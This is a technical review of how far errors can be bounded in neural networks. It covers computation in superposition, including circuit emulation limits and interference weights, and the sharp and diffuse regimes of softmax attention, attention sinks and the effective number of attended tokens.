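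Under these conditions, a network with 2L layers can emulate a circuit with L layers of F gates each if its width is about

n = F^(2/3) k²,

up to powers of log F. The depth L can be as large as any fixed power of F, and the chance of failure on a given input falls faster than any power of 1/F.

For fixed k, a network of width n can therefore emulate circuits of width about n^(3/2), which is 262,144 at n = 4,096. But F falls steeply as k grows. Solving the formula for F gives n^(3/2)/k³, so F is 4,096 with four active features, equal to the number of neurons, and 1 with the 64 active features assumed in earlier examples. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, and a better construction may exist, but this one guarantees nothing useful at the size of current language models.

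### How many gates fit in a layer

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the size of any network by counting the functions it must be able to compute. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so there are about (5 × 10¹¹)^(1,000,000) ordered lists of a million ANDs. A network that can be set to compute any of these lists needs different weights for each, so its weights must hold at least 39 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, they would fill a square matrix of width 2,200.

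Specifying a circuit of F gates generally requires on the order of F log F bits. A network with n neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features. The limit has the same form even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is less than one half. Storing features has no comparable limit, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n.

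Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs write to that set. With a bias of −1, the neurons in the set stay on only if both inputs are on. The next steps average over each set and cut off the remaining noise, so the outputs are exact and can feed another such computation. This works well for inputs that few gates use, which means at most about 32 gates in a network with a million. Inputs that more gates use need a different method.

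| | Gates computed with n neurons per layer | Cost of k active features | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | n^(3/2) | divides the number of gates by k³ | on a negligible share of inputs |
| Adler and Shavit's network | n²/log² n | multiplies the width by about k × 2ᵏ | none |
| Limit for any network | n²/log n | holds even for k = 2 | allowed on a fixed fraction below half |

The factor 2ᵏ makes the exact network impractical for more than a few active features. At k = 8, k × 2ᵏ is already 2,048.

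### Noise from circuits that are switched off

Networks also do computations that take several steps and involve ordinary numbers, not just on/off features. A more general construction packs M small networks, or circuits, into one large network. Each circuit has d neurons per layer, the large network has n, and at most k circuits are active on any input. If Md exceeds n, the circuits have to share neurons. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network, so that any two neurons from different circuits have at most one of these in common.

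In the first layer, active circuits leak into the inactive ones that share their neurons. Each active circuit adds a squared error of about d/n, so an inactive circuit receives about kd/n. In the second layer, some of this noise returns to the active circuits. An inactive circuit computes nothing, but its weights are still part of the large network's matrices, and they pass on whatever noise arrives. Each of the M circuits returns a fraction d/n of its squared error, for a total of

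M × (d/n) × (kd/n) = kMd²/n².

Every further layer adds about the same amount, so the typical error in an active circuit at layer l is

√((l − 1) kMd²/n²), for l of at least 2.

The first layer doesn't have this noise because the designer can place its inputs exactly where it needs them. A single-layer experiment would therefore miss the largest source of error.

The first published version of this construction got the errors for several layers wrong. If noise can pass freely from one inactive circuit to another, each layer multiplies it by √(Md/n), which exceeds 1 whenever the circuits have to share neurons, so the errors keep growing from layer to layer. The corrected version requires an inactive circuit to output exactly zero when it receives only a little noise. Noise can then pass only through neurons that active circuits are using. To keep every circuit accurate on every input, M can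 be at most about n²/(k²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The total number of weights in the circuits, Md², therefore cannot exceed the number in the large network, which agrees with Adler and Shavit's counting argument.

A follow-up experiment tested this on a network with hand-coded weights. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits of width 4, which would need 2,228 neurons per layer without sharing. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer if its on/off signal was on. An error of 1 meant the result was no better than guessing the average.

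The average circuit stayed below this error for the first three of five rotations. With one circuit active at a time, every circuit beat guessing for two rotations. With two active, every circuit beat guessing for only one rotation, and with three active, at least one circuit failed to beat guessing at the first rotation.

A refined version of the formula predicted the errors well while they were small, but the errors later grew much faster than predicted. The on/off signals tolerate an error of up to 0.25. Once the noise exceeded this, inactive circuits began to switch on and let more noise through, which switched on still more circuits. The formula can't predict this cascade because it is based on the assumption that inactive circuits stay off.

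In this experiment, the predictions held while Md²/n² was below about 0.004. For this network, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if each had its own neurons. If the same limit held at a width of 16,384, it would allow about 67,000 circuits, 16 times as many as would fit without sharing. Active error correction, which the experiment did not use, might allow more.

### The average number of errors and the chance of any error

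A tiny error rate per gate doesn't guarantee that a layer usually works. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another version of *The Ball and the Box*, studies a layer that reads features from random directions. The layer has one output unit for every pair of features. Each unit adds the readings of its two features and switches on if the sum exceeds a cutoff between 1 and 2.

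In one simulation, about 10¹² features shared a width of about 369,000, and 1,024 of them were active. With the cutoff at 1.5, a unit with exactly one active feature was wrong about once in 10¹¹ cases. But there were about 10¹⁵ such units, so roughly 10,000 of them were wrong on an average input. Only 2 of 4,096 simulated inputs produced no errors.

Moving the cutoff to about 1.6 raised this to 3,984 inputs. Units with one active feature far outnumber those with two, so it helps to leave them a wider margin.

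The average can also mislead in the other direction, because errors come in bursts. Every pair reuses the same F readings, so one unusually high reading can make a huge number of units fail together. If one input in 10¹⁰ caused 10³⁰ errors and the others caused none, the average would be 10²⁰ errors per input even though the layer almost never failed. In an extreme simulation with about 10¹⁹³ features, all 4,096 inputs gave perfect results, yet the calculated average was 2.8 × 10¹⁹ wrong units per input.

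A bound on the expected total number of errors also limits the fraction of inputs with any error, though this limit can be loose. If the expected total is 0.01, at most 1 percent of inputs can have an error.

For 64 active features out of a million, the formulas of Li and colleagues give the following widths:

| Requirement | Cutoff at 1.5 | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors close to zero | 18,400 | 13,000 |
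| No errors on most inputs | 17,000 | 12,400 |

The choice of cutoff matters much more here than the choice of requirement. The two requirements differ by as much as a factor of two only when log F is much larger than log k.

This layer gives each pair its own output unit, so only the layer's inputs are in superposition. To continue the computation, the network would have to store the results in superposition too, and 64 active features produce 2,016 active pairs. Li and colleagues prove that, with the 1.5 cutoff, a width of about 16 K log Q is enough for several layers that write to a common stream. Here K is the largest number of outputs active in the stream at any time, and Q is the total number of readings.

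More readings increase the required width only slightly, because it depends on Q only through its logarithm. But if each layer adds 64 active outputs and no layer erases old ones, K reaches 6,400 after 100 layers, and the required width grows a hundredfold even before accounting for the increase in Q.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a network that seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. It had a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest.

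*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network encodes its inputs in directions that are not quite perpendicular, and a residual connection carries them past the neurons to the output. Each output therefore contains a little of the other inputs. The neurons can lower the loss by compensating for this mixture, without computing more ReLUs.

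The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing. A network that had learned with mixing also returned to the simple solution's loss as soon as they continued training it without mixing.

Superposition did appear when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the loss. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total square, but the fourth power counts the single large error a hundred times as heavily. Spreading small errors over all the inputs then gives a much lower loss than ignoring half of them.

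Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network computed all 100 ReLUs about equally well. Its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution they knew without superposition. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 of these sets. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's set of the same size, the largest output always switched to the second input. They could also replace the trained weights with a designed code and three adjustable numbers, which raised the loss by 12 percent. These results are strong evidence that training can find sparse codewords like those in Hänni and colleagues' construction.

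Borobia and colleagues found the same contrast in 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons. Networks trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum interference for a linear readout, while those trained with the fourth power of the error came within 0.02 percent of the minimum. Language models train with cross-entropy, so neither result directly shows what they learn.

These toy networks also have only one layer of neurons, so they don't need to stop noise from accumulating. In preliminary experiments with other one-layer toy networks, circuits were spread over many neurons until the researchers added noise to the inputs to imitate an earlier layer. Each circuit then used only a small set of neurons. It is still unknown whether training produces whole error-correction layers in deeper networks.

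### Error correction in language models

If a language model corrects errors, small changes to its activations should barely affect its output, while larger ones should change it abruptly. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel that found such plateaus, where small changes have little effect, around the activations of GPT-2 small. They regard it as weak evidence of error correction. A plateau could also appear without any error correction if later layers make little use of the direction of the change.

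Being able to read a computed feature from a network is even weaker evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights represents the ANDs of all pairs of its sparse inputs. To read one of these ANDs, we add the activations of the neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtract those of the others. The ANDs can be read without any training, and later layers may never use them.

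### Interference weights

Superposition affects the connections between features as well as their values. If we know the features in two layers, we can multiply the network's matrices to find how strongly each feature in the first layer influences each one in the second. Some of these connections are useful, and others exist only because feature directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the second kind interference weights.

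A toy network that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions was trained twice, starting from different random weights. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a similar pattern in one-layer language models.

Useful and interfering weights can be equally strong, so discarding the weakest connections isn't enough to remove the interference. One could delete each connection and measure the change in loss, but two layers of ten million features each have 10¹⁴ possible connections between them. Olah and colleagues stress that their note is preliminary and that they have little confidence in its details.

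They think an analysis of a model's alignment can quite likely ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced. An estimate of the network's actual output can't ignore these weights without justification, because the network uses them whether or not they serve a purpose, and the effects of many tiny weights can add up.

### Which bounds carry over to trained networks

Adler and Shavit's limit also applies to trained networks, but it concerns arbitrary collections of gates. A trained network could compute more features if those features have structure in common. For instance, all the facts whose answer is "Paris" could share neurons. Early attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 small into independent parts have rarely found more parts than a layer has neurons, so real models may be far from the limit.

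The guarantees that errors stay small apply only to hand-built networks or to readouts from random directions. The constructions that bound errors through many layers have no attention or residual stream. In a transformer, the residual stream carries an error forward unless some layer writes the opposite of that error into it.

Rounding also relies on functions that are exactly flat over some range, but smooth activation functions such as GELU always let a little noise through. To prove a similar bound for a trained transformer, someone would have to show that its layers remove noise faster than they add it, even when related features are active together.

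## What can be bounded when attention is sharp?

When one token's score is far above all the others, an attention head nearly copies that token's value, and we can bound the error for any weights and any input. The small parameter is Te^(−Δ), where T is the number of tokens and Δ is the gap between the two highest scores. As T grows, Δ has to grow like log T to keep this parameter small. The bound is for a given highest-scoring token, but an average over inputs also depends on how often each token scores highest.

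### From softmax to copying

Recall that an attention head averages one vector from each token, the token's value vⱼ. The weights are the softmax of the scores sⱼ:

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(sᵢ)

Suppose that token m has the top score and leads every other token by at least Δ. If we divide the numerator and denominator by e^(sₘ), token m contributes 1 to the denominator and the others together contribute at most

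S = (T − 1)e^(−Δ).

The stray weight, the total weight on the other tokens, is therefore at most S/(1 + S). The output differs from vₘ by the sum of aⱼ(vⱼ − vₘ) over those tokens, so the error is at most twice the stray weight times the length of the longest value vector. As Δ grows, the head approaches hard attention, which copies vₘ exactly.

| Tokens T | Largest stray weight at Δ = 10 | Gap needed to keep it below 1% | Largest stray weight at Δ = 10, scores multiplied by log T / log 1,000 |
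|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 11.5 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 13.8 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 0.82 | 16.1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 18.4 | 0.002 |

Unlike the width expansion, this bound does not need random weights. We can also improve the estimate by keeping the top two tokens exactly, then the top three, and so on. Each step leaves fewer stray tokens, and their scores are further below the top score.

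### Why bounded scores spread out

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that every softmax head in a trained network with a finite vocabulary must lose its focus in a long enough context. If a head's highest and lowest scores over T tokens differ by δ, each attention weight is at most e^δ/T. Because the network's parameters are fixed and its vocabulary is finite, its activations stay within a bounded region however long the input is. This puts a ceiling on δ, so every attention weight tends to zero as T grows.

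The context may have to be extremely long before the spread δ stops a head from concentrating on one token. In the open language models Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, the average spread across heads was 5.7 and 5.8 on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. With a spread of 5.7, no token in a file of that length can get more than about 7 percent of the weight, so a typical head could not copy. But the largest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.7, which would let one token keep half the weight in a context of 10¹⁴ tokens.

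Veličković and colleagues also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the set size.

Switching a trained network to hard attention would stop its attention from spreading across items, but it can make the answers worse. A head needs large parameters to be sharp, and these encourage overfitting and make the wrong item more likely to score highest. When that happens, hard attention gives the right item no weight, whereas soft attention would still give it some.

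### Scaling scores with log T

A common remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the context. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes Scalable-Softmax, in which the factor is s log T and each head learns its own s. The stray weight is then at most about T^(1 − sΔ), which shrinks as the context grows if Δ exceeds 1/s. The last column of the table shows a variant from the Qwen models, which divide log T by the log of the training length. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) lists Llama 4 among the other models that scale the scores with log T.

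Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* that the right multiplier for attention scores is of order log T in a simplified model where all tokens are equally similar to one another. Each token averages over the whole context if the multiplier is too small and attends only to itself if it is too large. But for independent Gaussian scores, they find that √(log T) is enough.

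Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the difference by counting competitors. Let N(t) be the number of tokens, including the winner, whose scores are within t of the top. With a multiplier β, each of them has at least e^(−βt) times the winner's weight, so together they can swamp the winner if log N(t) is much larger than βt. The critical multiplier is therefore the largest value of

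log N(t) / t

over all t. If every competitor trails by exactly Δ, this is log T/Δ, which grows like log T for a fixed gap. Other arrangements of scores give other powers. In Qwen-7B-Chat, running beyond its training length, a power of about 2 to 2.5 of log T predicted text best. When a GPT model with 124 million parameters learned its own multipliers, they grew roughly as (log T) to the power 0.35 to 0.5.

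Experiments with log T scaling have had mixed results:

- Nakanishi's model with 162 million parameters trained on 1,024 tokens at a time, and could still retrieve a key fact fairly accurately from contexts about ten times as long.
- *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) also tested retrieval from long contexts. A constant multiplier of 1.5 helped, and one that grew with the log of the position helped more.
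- Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, found that Scalable-Softmax lowered average test accuracy by 6 percentage points in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, training diverged. However, they did not tune the settings for each method, and their contexts had only 1,024 tokens, which leaves little spreading to fix.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the relevant document in a collection. As the collection grew, that document's share of the attention output in one layer fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual heads still gave it the top score more often than the model named it, so part of the failure came from the document losing attention weight rather than from heads favoring the wrong document. The largest gain was at a million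 tokens, where log scaling, combined with attending to fewer documents in the middle layers, raised accuracy from 0.2 to 20.0 percent. A conventional search model scored 20.2 percent.

For our purposes, scaling only helps if the network already uses it. Adding it afterwards would give us an estimate for a different network.

### Errors through many layers

Sharper attention adds less error of its own, but it can amplify errors from earlier layers. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, compared a network that uses hard attention with the same network using softmax. Suppose that every score is multiplied by β and that the inputs to a layer are wrong by at most ε. The outputs are then wrong by at most

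Kx (T e^(−βΔ) + βxε),

where K depends on the weights and x is the size of the largest number in the network's input vectors, or 1 if that is larger. Increasing β shrinks the first term exponentially but enlarges the second only in proportion. A β of order

(1/Δ) log(Tx/Δ)

is therefore enough to make the final error smaller than any chosen power of 1/T.

The constant in this result grows exponentially with depth. For a network of width n, the proof allows activations to grow by a factor of 2(n² + 1)(n + 1) per layer, even if no weight exceeds 1. At a width of 4,096, that factor is about 10¹¹. The proof leaves out normalisation, which would limit this growth. As it stands, the bound is too large to be useful for a language model.

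A head that scores one token well above the rest does much better than this worst case. If every score is wrong by at most 1, the gap shrinks by at most 2. With 100,000 tokens and a gap of 16, the same token still scores highest, and the limit on the stray weight rises only from 0.011 to 0.077. The gap protects the choice of token from small errors, much as rounding protected features that were on or off, but any error already in the copied value remains.

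Yang and colleagues also build networks that remove this remaining error. The networks use only the values 0 and 1, and after each attention step an MLP rounds anything below 1/4 to 0 and anything above 3/4 to 1. In one design, the scores fall by at least γ with each position away from the highest-scoring one, so the attention weights on other positions shrink geometrically. The error is then at most 4e^(−γ) at any context length T. With γ = 3 this bound is about 0.2, which is below 1/4, so the rounding removes the error. But the scores must span a range proportional to T, so this design needs a multiplier or position signals that grow with T.

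### How common are near-ties?

Hard attention's choice of token is a discontinuous function of the input. Near a tie, a tiny change in the scores can switch the top-scoring token and make the output jump from one value to another. Softmax moves smoothly between the two values, so an expansion around a single top-scoring token fails there.

Hayase and Karakida's measurements suggest that near-ties are common. In Qwen-7B-Chat, at context lengths beyond those it trained on, two or more tokens tied for the top score, to within numerical precision, in 7 to 9 percent of cases. In the 124-million-parameter GPT model, this happened in 3 to 6 percent of cases. After excluding these ties, a typical case in Qwen with a context of 32,768 tokens had about four tokens within 0.33 of the top score, including the top-scoring token. Without a multiplier, a token that trails by 0.33 gets 72 percent as much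 weight as the top-scoring token, so this head was not copying any single token.

Some near-ties may be unavoidable. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) proves upper limits, which depend on input length, on the gap between the two highest scores in two kinds of hand-built heads. But a near-tie only matters if the tied tokens have different values. Repeats of the same word may have nearly equal values, in which case it hardly matters which one scores higher.

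### Averaging over which token wins

Near-ties do less damage to an average over inputs than to single outputs. Take a head with two tokens, and let g be the first token's score minus the second's. Softmax gives the first token the weight 1/(1 + e^(−g)), while hard attention gives it 1 if g is positive and 0 otherwise. If g varies smoothly over inputs with probability density p, the average softmax weight is

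P(g > 0) − (π²/6) p′(0) + …

Later terms contain higher derivatives of p at zero. If g typically varies by σ, each term is about 1/σ² times the one before, so 1/σ² acts as the small parameter. Physicists use the same series, the Sommerfeld expansion, for electrons in cold metals.

For example, suppose the gap g between two scores is Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. Hard attention gives an average weight of 0.841, the first correction lowers it to 0.825, and the true value is 0.827. On about 10 percent of inputs, the two scores are within 1 of each other, and hard attention gets the weight wrong by between 0.27 and 0.5. But these errors largely cancel in the average because they have opposite signs on the two sides of a tie.

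This requires a smooth density and values that don't depend strongly on g. The exact ties in Qwen would violate the smoothness condition. Even when both conditions hold, the average may not be enough for the next layer, because the head's outputs form two clusters, one near each value, and a single Gaussian describes them poorly.

With T tokens, the average output under hard attention is

Σⱼ P(token j wins) × E[vⱼ, given that token j wins],

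so we need the probability that each token wins. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, solve a model where these probabilities follow from the geometry. A head compares a fixed query vector with T random vectors, called keys, that represent the tokens. At a critical multiplier, the few keys nearest to the query share the weight in random proportions, and Bruno and colleagues derive the distribution of these proportions and of the output. Well above it, the nearest key takes everything.

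For keys spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the critical multiplier grows as T^(2/(d−1)), eventually faster than any power of log T. With d = 11, a context 100 times longer requires a multiplier 2.5 times as large. The main theorems assume independent keys. The results also hold under weak dependence, but words in a text can depend strongly on one another.

### Induction heads as the favourable case

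An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text, the head predicts "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. This suits the sharp limit because a token either matches or doesn't. An ideal head gives every match the same score and every other token a much lower one, so a small change in the activations does not create new near-ties.

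Several earlier tokens may match, but we don't have to choose between them. If m tokens share the top score, softmax splits the weight evenly among them, and the stray weight is at most S/(1 + S) with

S = ((T − m)/m) e^(−Δ).

With three matches among 10,000 tokens and a gap of 12, the stray weight is at most 0.02. If "cat" followed two of the matches and "dog" followed the third, the head copies a mixture of two thirds "cat" and one third "dog". We then need only the statistics of repeated words in the text to estimate the average output, and these are much easier to obtain than the winning probabilities of 10,000 tokens.

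Copying only the most recent match is harder. Yang and colleagues do it by adding a small bonus for later positions. Their bonus differs by only 1/(2T) between neighbouring positions, so their multiplier has to grow in proportion to T instead of log T.

Long contexts also weaken copying heads that select the right token. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) shows that a rule for selecting a token can carry over to longer inputs while the selected token still loses weight. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that even leading models have trouble copying text. One of its proofs uses the same condition as the bound above, that the right token's lead must outweigh the number of competing tokens.

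## What can be bounded when attention is diffuse, and which heads fit either case?

When a head's scores are nearly equal, its output is close to a plain average of the values, and we can bound the error for any weights and any input. The small parameter is the spread of the scores, but this spread is not small in typical trained heads. A head with unequal scores can still average over many tokens, but its output is predictable only if the values are nearly independent. Measurements suggest that typical heads fit neither the sharp nor the diffuse limit.

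### The effective number of tokens

Suppose that a head's attention weights aⱼ are fixed, and that the values vⱼ vary from text to text around a known mean. If the values are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the output Σ aⱼvⱼ is σ² Σ aⱼ². The effective number of tokens is therefore

N = 1 / Σ aⱼ²,

which is 1 when one token has all the weight and T when all T tokens share it equally. The output fluctuates by σ/√N. With N = 1,000 this is 3 percent of a single value's fluctuation, small enough that we could replace the output by its mean before passing it to the next layer.

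If every pair of values has correlation ρ, the variance becomes

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

| Effective tokens N | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Each entry is the output's fluctuation as a fraction of a single value's. With a correlation of 0.05, averaging over a thousand tokens reduces the fluctuation no more than averaging over 20 independent ones, and a longer context reduces it only slightly further.

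Some correlation is unavoidable, because a text in French or about football shifts many values together. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the value vectors of tokens after the first have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. This figure overstates the problem if part of the common direction is the same in every text, because an estimate can include that part in the mean. One could also estimate a separate mean for each language or topic and treat only the remainder as noise.

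### When the scores are nearly equal

A different expansion needs no independence. Let δ be half the difference between the highest and lowest scores. If δ is small, the softmax weights are approximately

aⱼ ≈ (1/T)(1 + sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score. The output is then approximately

v̄ + Cov(s, v),

where v̄ is the average value and the covariance is taken across the tokens of one context. If the longest value vector has length V, the plain average v̄ is wrong by at most δV, and adding the covariance reduces the error to at most δ²V. To derive both bounds, we differentiate the output as the scores grow from zero to their actual size. For δ = 0.1, they are 10 percent and 1 percent of V.

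The later terms are higher cumulants of the scores and values. If scores and values are jointly Gaussian across a very long context, these terms vanish, and the linear formula works even for large δ. But a few high-scoring tokens can make it inaccurate. If 1 percent of the tokens score 3 points above the rest, together they receive 17 percent of the weight, but the linear formula gives them only 4 percent. The standard deviation of the scores in this example is just 0.3, so a small standard deviation doesn't guarantee a small error.

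Most trained heads lie outside the range of this expansion. Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of about 5.7 in the Gemma models, which gives δ = 2.9, so the error bounds exceed the length of the longest value vector.

### Replacing heads with their averages

Treating attention as diffuse works very well at the start of training. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured the average attention from each vocabulary token to each other token. They then ran Pythia models with every head replaced by a version that uses these averages and ignores word order. They did this only for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up 65 percent of the text.

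For about the first hundred training steps, the replacement left the loss almost unchanged in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, while the models' own loss fell by more than 3 nats. From around step 128, the increase in loss from the replacement grew sharply, and it kept growing after heads had learned to copy from context. At initialization, a head's attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5 across the vocabulary entries present, but by the end of training it varied by a factor of more than 20.

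For fully trained models, Adler and colleagues used average attention to predict each vocabulary entry's mean activations, layer by layer. The predictions pointed in nearly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 in GPT-2, 0.83 in Gemma-2 and 0.82 in Qwen3-14B. But the errors were 43 to 64 percent of an entry's typical distance from the overall mean.

Most of the error came from applying each MLP to an average input. Ignoring the covariance between attention and values lowered cosine similarity by at most about 0.005 per layer. That small covariance still accounts for much of what a head does with a particular context, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. The approximation therefore works better for a word's average over all its uses than for the model's behaviour on one prompt.

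### Tokens as interacting particles

Another approach follows all the tokens together. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treated them as particles that move under one another's influence as they pass through the layers. In the version that Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews, each token is a vector xᵢ of length 1, and depth plays the role of time:

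dxᵢ/dt = the part of Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ perpendicular to xᵢ.

The score between two tokens is β times their inner product, so similar tokens attract each other more strongly. The other tokens affect each token only through their overall distribution. As the number of tokens goes to infinity, we can describe this distribution with a single equation instead of tracking each token.

The main theorem is that in three or more dimensions, finitely many tokens converge to one point from almost every starting arrangement. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) proves that the convergence is exponential when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. For large β, well-separated groups of tokens first tighten into clusters, which then survive for a time exponential in β before they merge. A network with a few dozen layers could therefore end with several clusters. Rigollet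 also shows measurements in which the tokens' vectors become steadily more alike with depth in ALBERT, a language model that reuses the same weights in every layer.

Clustering undermines the averaging argument because it makes tokens correlated. The model of Chen and colleagues assumes that all tokens are equally similar. Suppose that every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.05 and each token's vector has length 1. If a head averages the tokens uniformly and adds the result to each one, their similarity rises to 0.17 in one layer. If we treat this similarity as a correlation, an average over 1,000 tokens in the next layer fluctuates by 0.42 of a single token's fluctuation, compared with 0.23 at the original similarity, so diffuse attention makes the next layer's average harder to predict.

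These theorems describe a much simpler model than a transformer. Rigollet's version has one head and no MLPs, its query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and every token can attend to later ones. Geshkovski and colleagues allow other matrices but keep them the same in every layer. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) also points out that the known results on convergence to the infinite-token limit are not uniform in time, so they do not guarantee that the error from having finitely many tokens stays small through many layers.

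### Moving from one limit to the other

In the equal-similarity model with a multiplier of γ log T, a token gives itself the weight

1 / (1 + T^(1 − γ(1 − ρ))),

where ρ is now the similarity between tokens. In an infinitely long context, this weight jumps from 0 to 1 at γ = 1/(1 − ρ). With 10,000 tokens the change is gradual. The weight is 0.14 when γ is 20 percent below the critical value and 0.86 when it is 20 percent above, so even this idealised head can easily lie between the limits.

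Bruno and colleagues calculated the errors of diffuse attention for independent random keys in d dimensions. With multiplier β, the head effectively averages over the m keys closest to the query, where m is roughly T/β^((d−1)/2). Its output differs from that of a perfect match by a predictable shift of order 1/β and a random fluctuation of order 1/√(βm). A larger β reduces the shift but leaves fewer keys to average.

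The diffuse range is narrow. For example, if d = 11 and T = 10,000, and we ignore constant factors, the random part overtakes the shift at β ≈ 4.6, when only about five keys contribute, and the head begins to select a single key at β ≈ 6.3. These thresholds are even closer together in higher dimensions.

In trained models, we can locate the transition from the attention scores. Hayase and Karakida estimated powers of log T for Qwen-7B-Chat by counting competitors with scores near the top, and their estimates were within 0.3 of the powers with which the model predicted text best.

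### Attention sinks

A head whose attention looks sharp may be doing very little. Attention weights must add up to one, so even a head with nothing to contribute has to put weight on some token. Many heads put it on an attention sink, a token that receives much more weight than its content justifies, usually the first token of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the highest weight in 98 percent of heads.

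In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from novels. On average, 60 percent of the attention weight went to sinks. Oskin defined sinks broadly, to include newlines, the first 64 positions, and any token that took more than 5 percent of a passage's attention.

Sinks distort the effective number of tokens. If a head gives 60 percent of its weight to a sink and spreads the rest evenly over 100 tokens, then N is only 2.8. Yet everything the head reads from the text is an average over 100 tokens. For estimation we should write the output as

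b·v₀ + (1 − b)·(weighted average of the other values),

where b is the sink's weight and v₀ its value. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the enlarged activations behind sinks hardly depend on the text, so v₀ is nearly constant. The factor 1 − b also shrinks the remaining fluctuations. With 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.05, they fall from 0.24 to 0.10 of a single value's fluctuation.

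We can't drop the sink's term, even though its value vector is short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that this vector points partly away from the others, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. It therefore cancels part of the shared component that builds up from many small attention weights. When they set the vector to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, the model predicted text less well. An estimate also needs the distribution of b, which scales the head's whole output.

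Separating out the first token is not always enough either. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional sinks that appear in the middle layers of some models. In one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they were at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. Some newer models have a learned sink parameter that can absorb attention weight without using a token. But *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can still receive substantial weight in one of them, DeepSeek-V4.

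### Where trained heads lie

If we accept an error of 10 percent, the sharp limit requires the top token to have at least 95 percent of the weight, so N is at most about 1.1. The diffuse limit requires N to be at least 100, even if the values are independent. Neither limit applies when N is between about 1.1 and 100.

Typical measurements fall in this gap. Most studies report the entropy H of the attention weights, which corresponds to e^H equally weighted tokens, and e^H is never smaller than N. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an average entropy of 1.21 for Llama 3.1 8B, or about 3 tokens. Without the first token it is 2.61, or about 14 tokens. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) similarly reports an effective 11 tokens for an unmodified model, with 42 percent of the weight on the first one. Even if the values were independent, an average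 over 14 tokens would fluctuate 27 percent as much as a single value.

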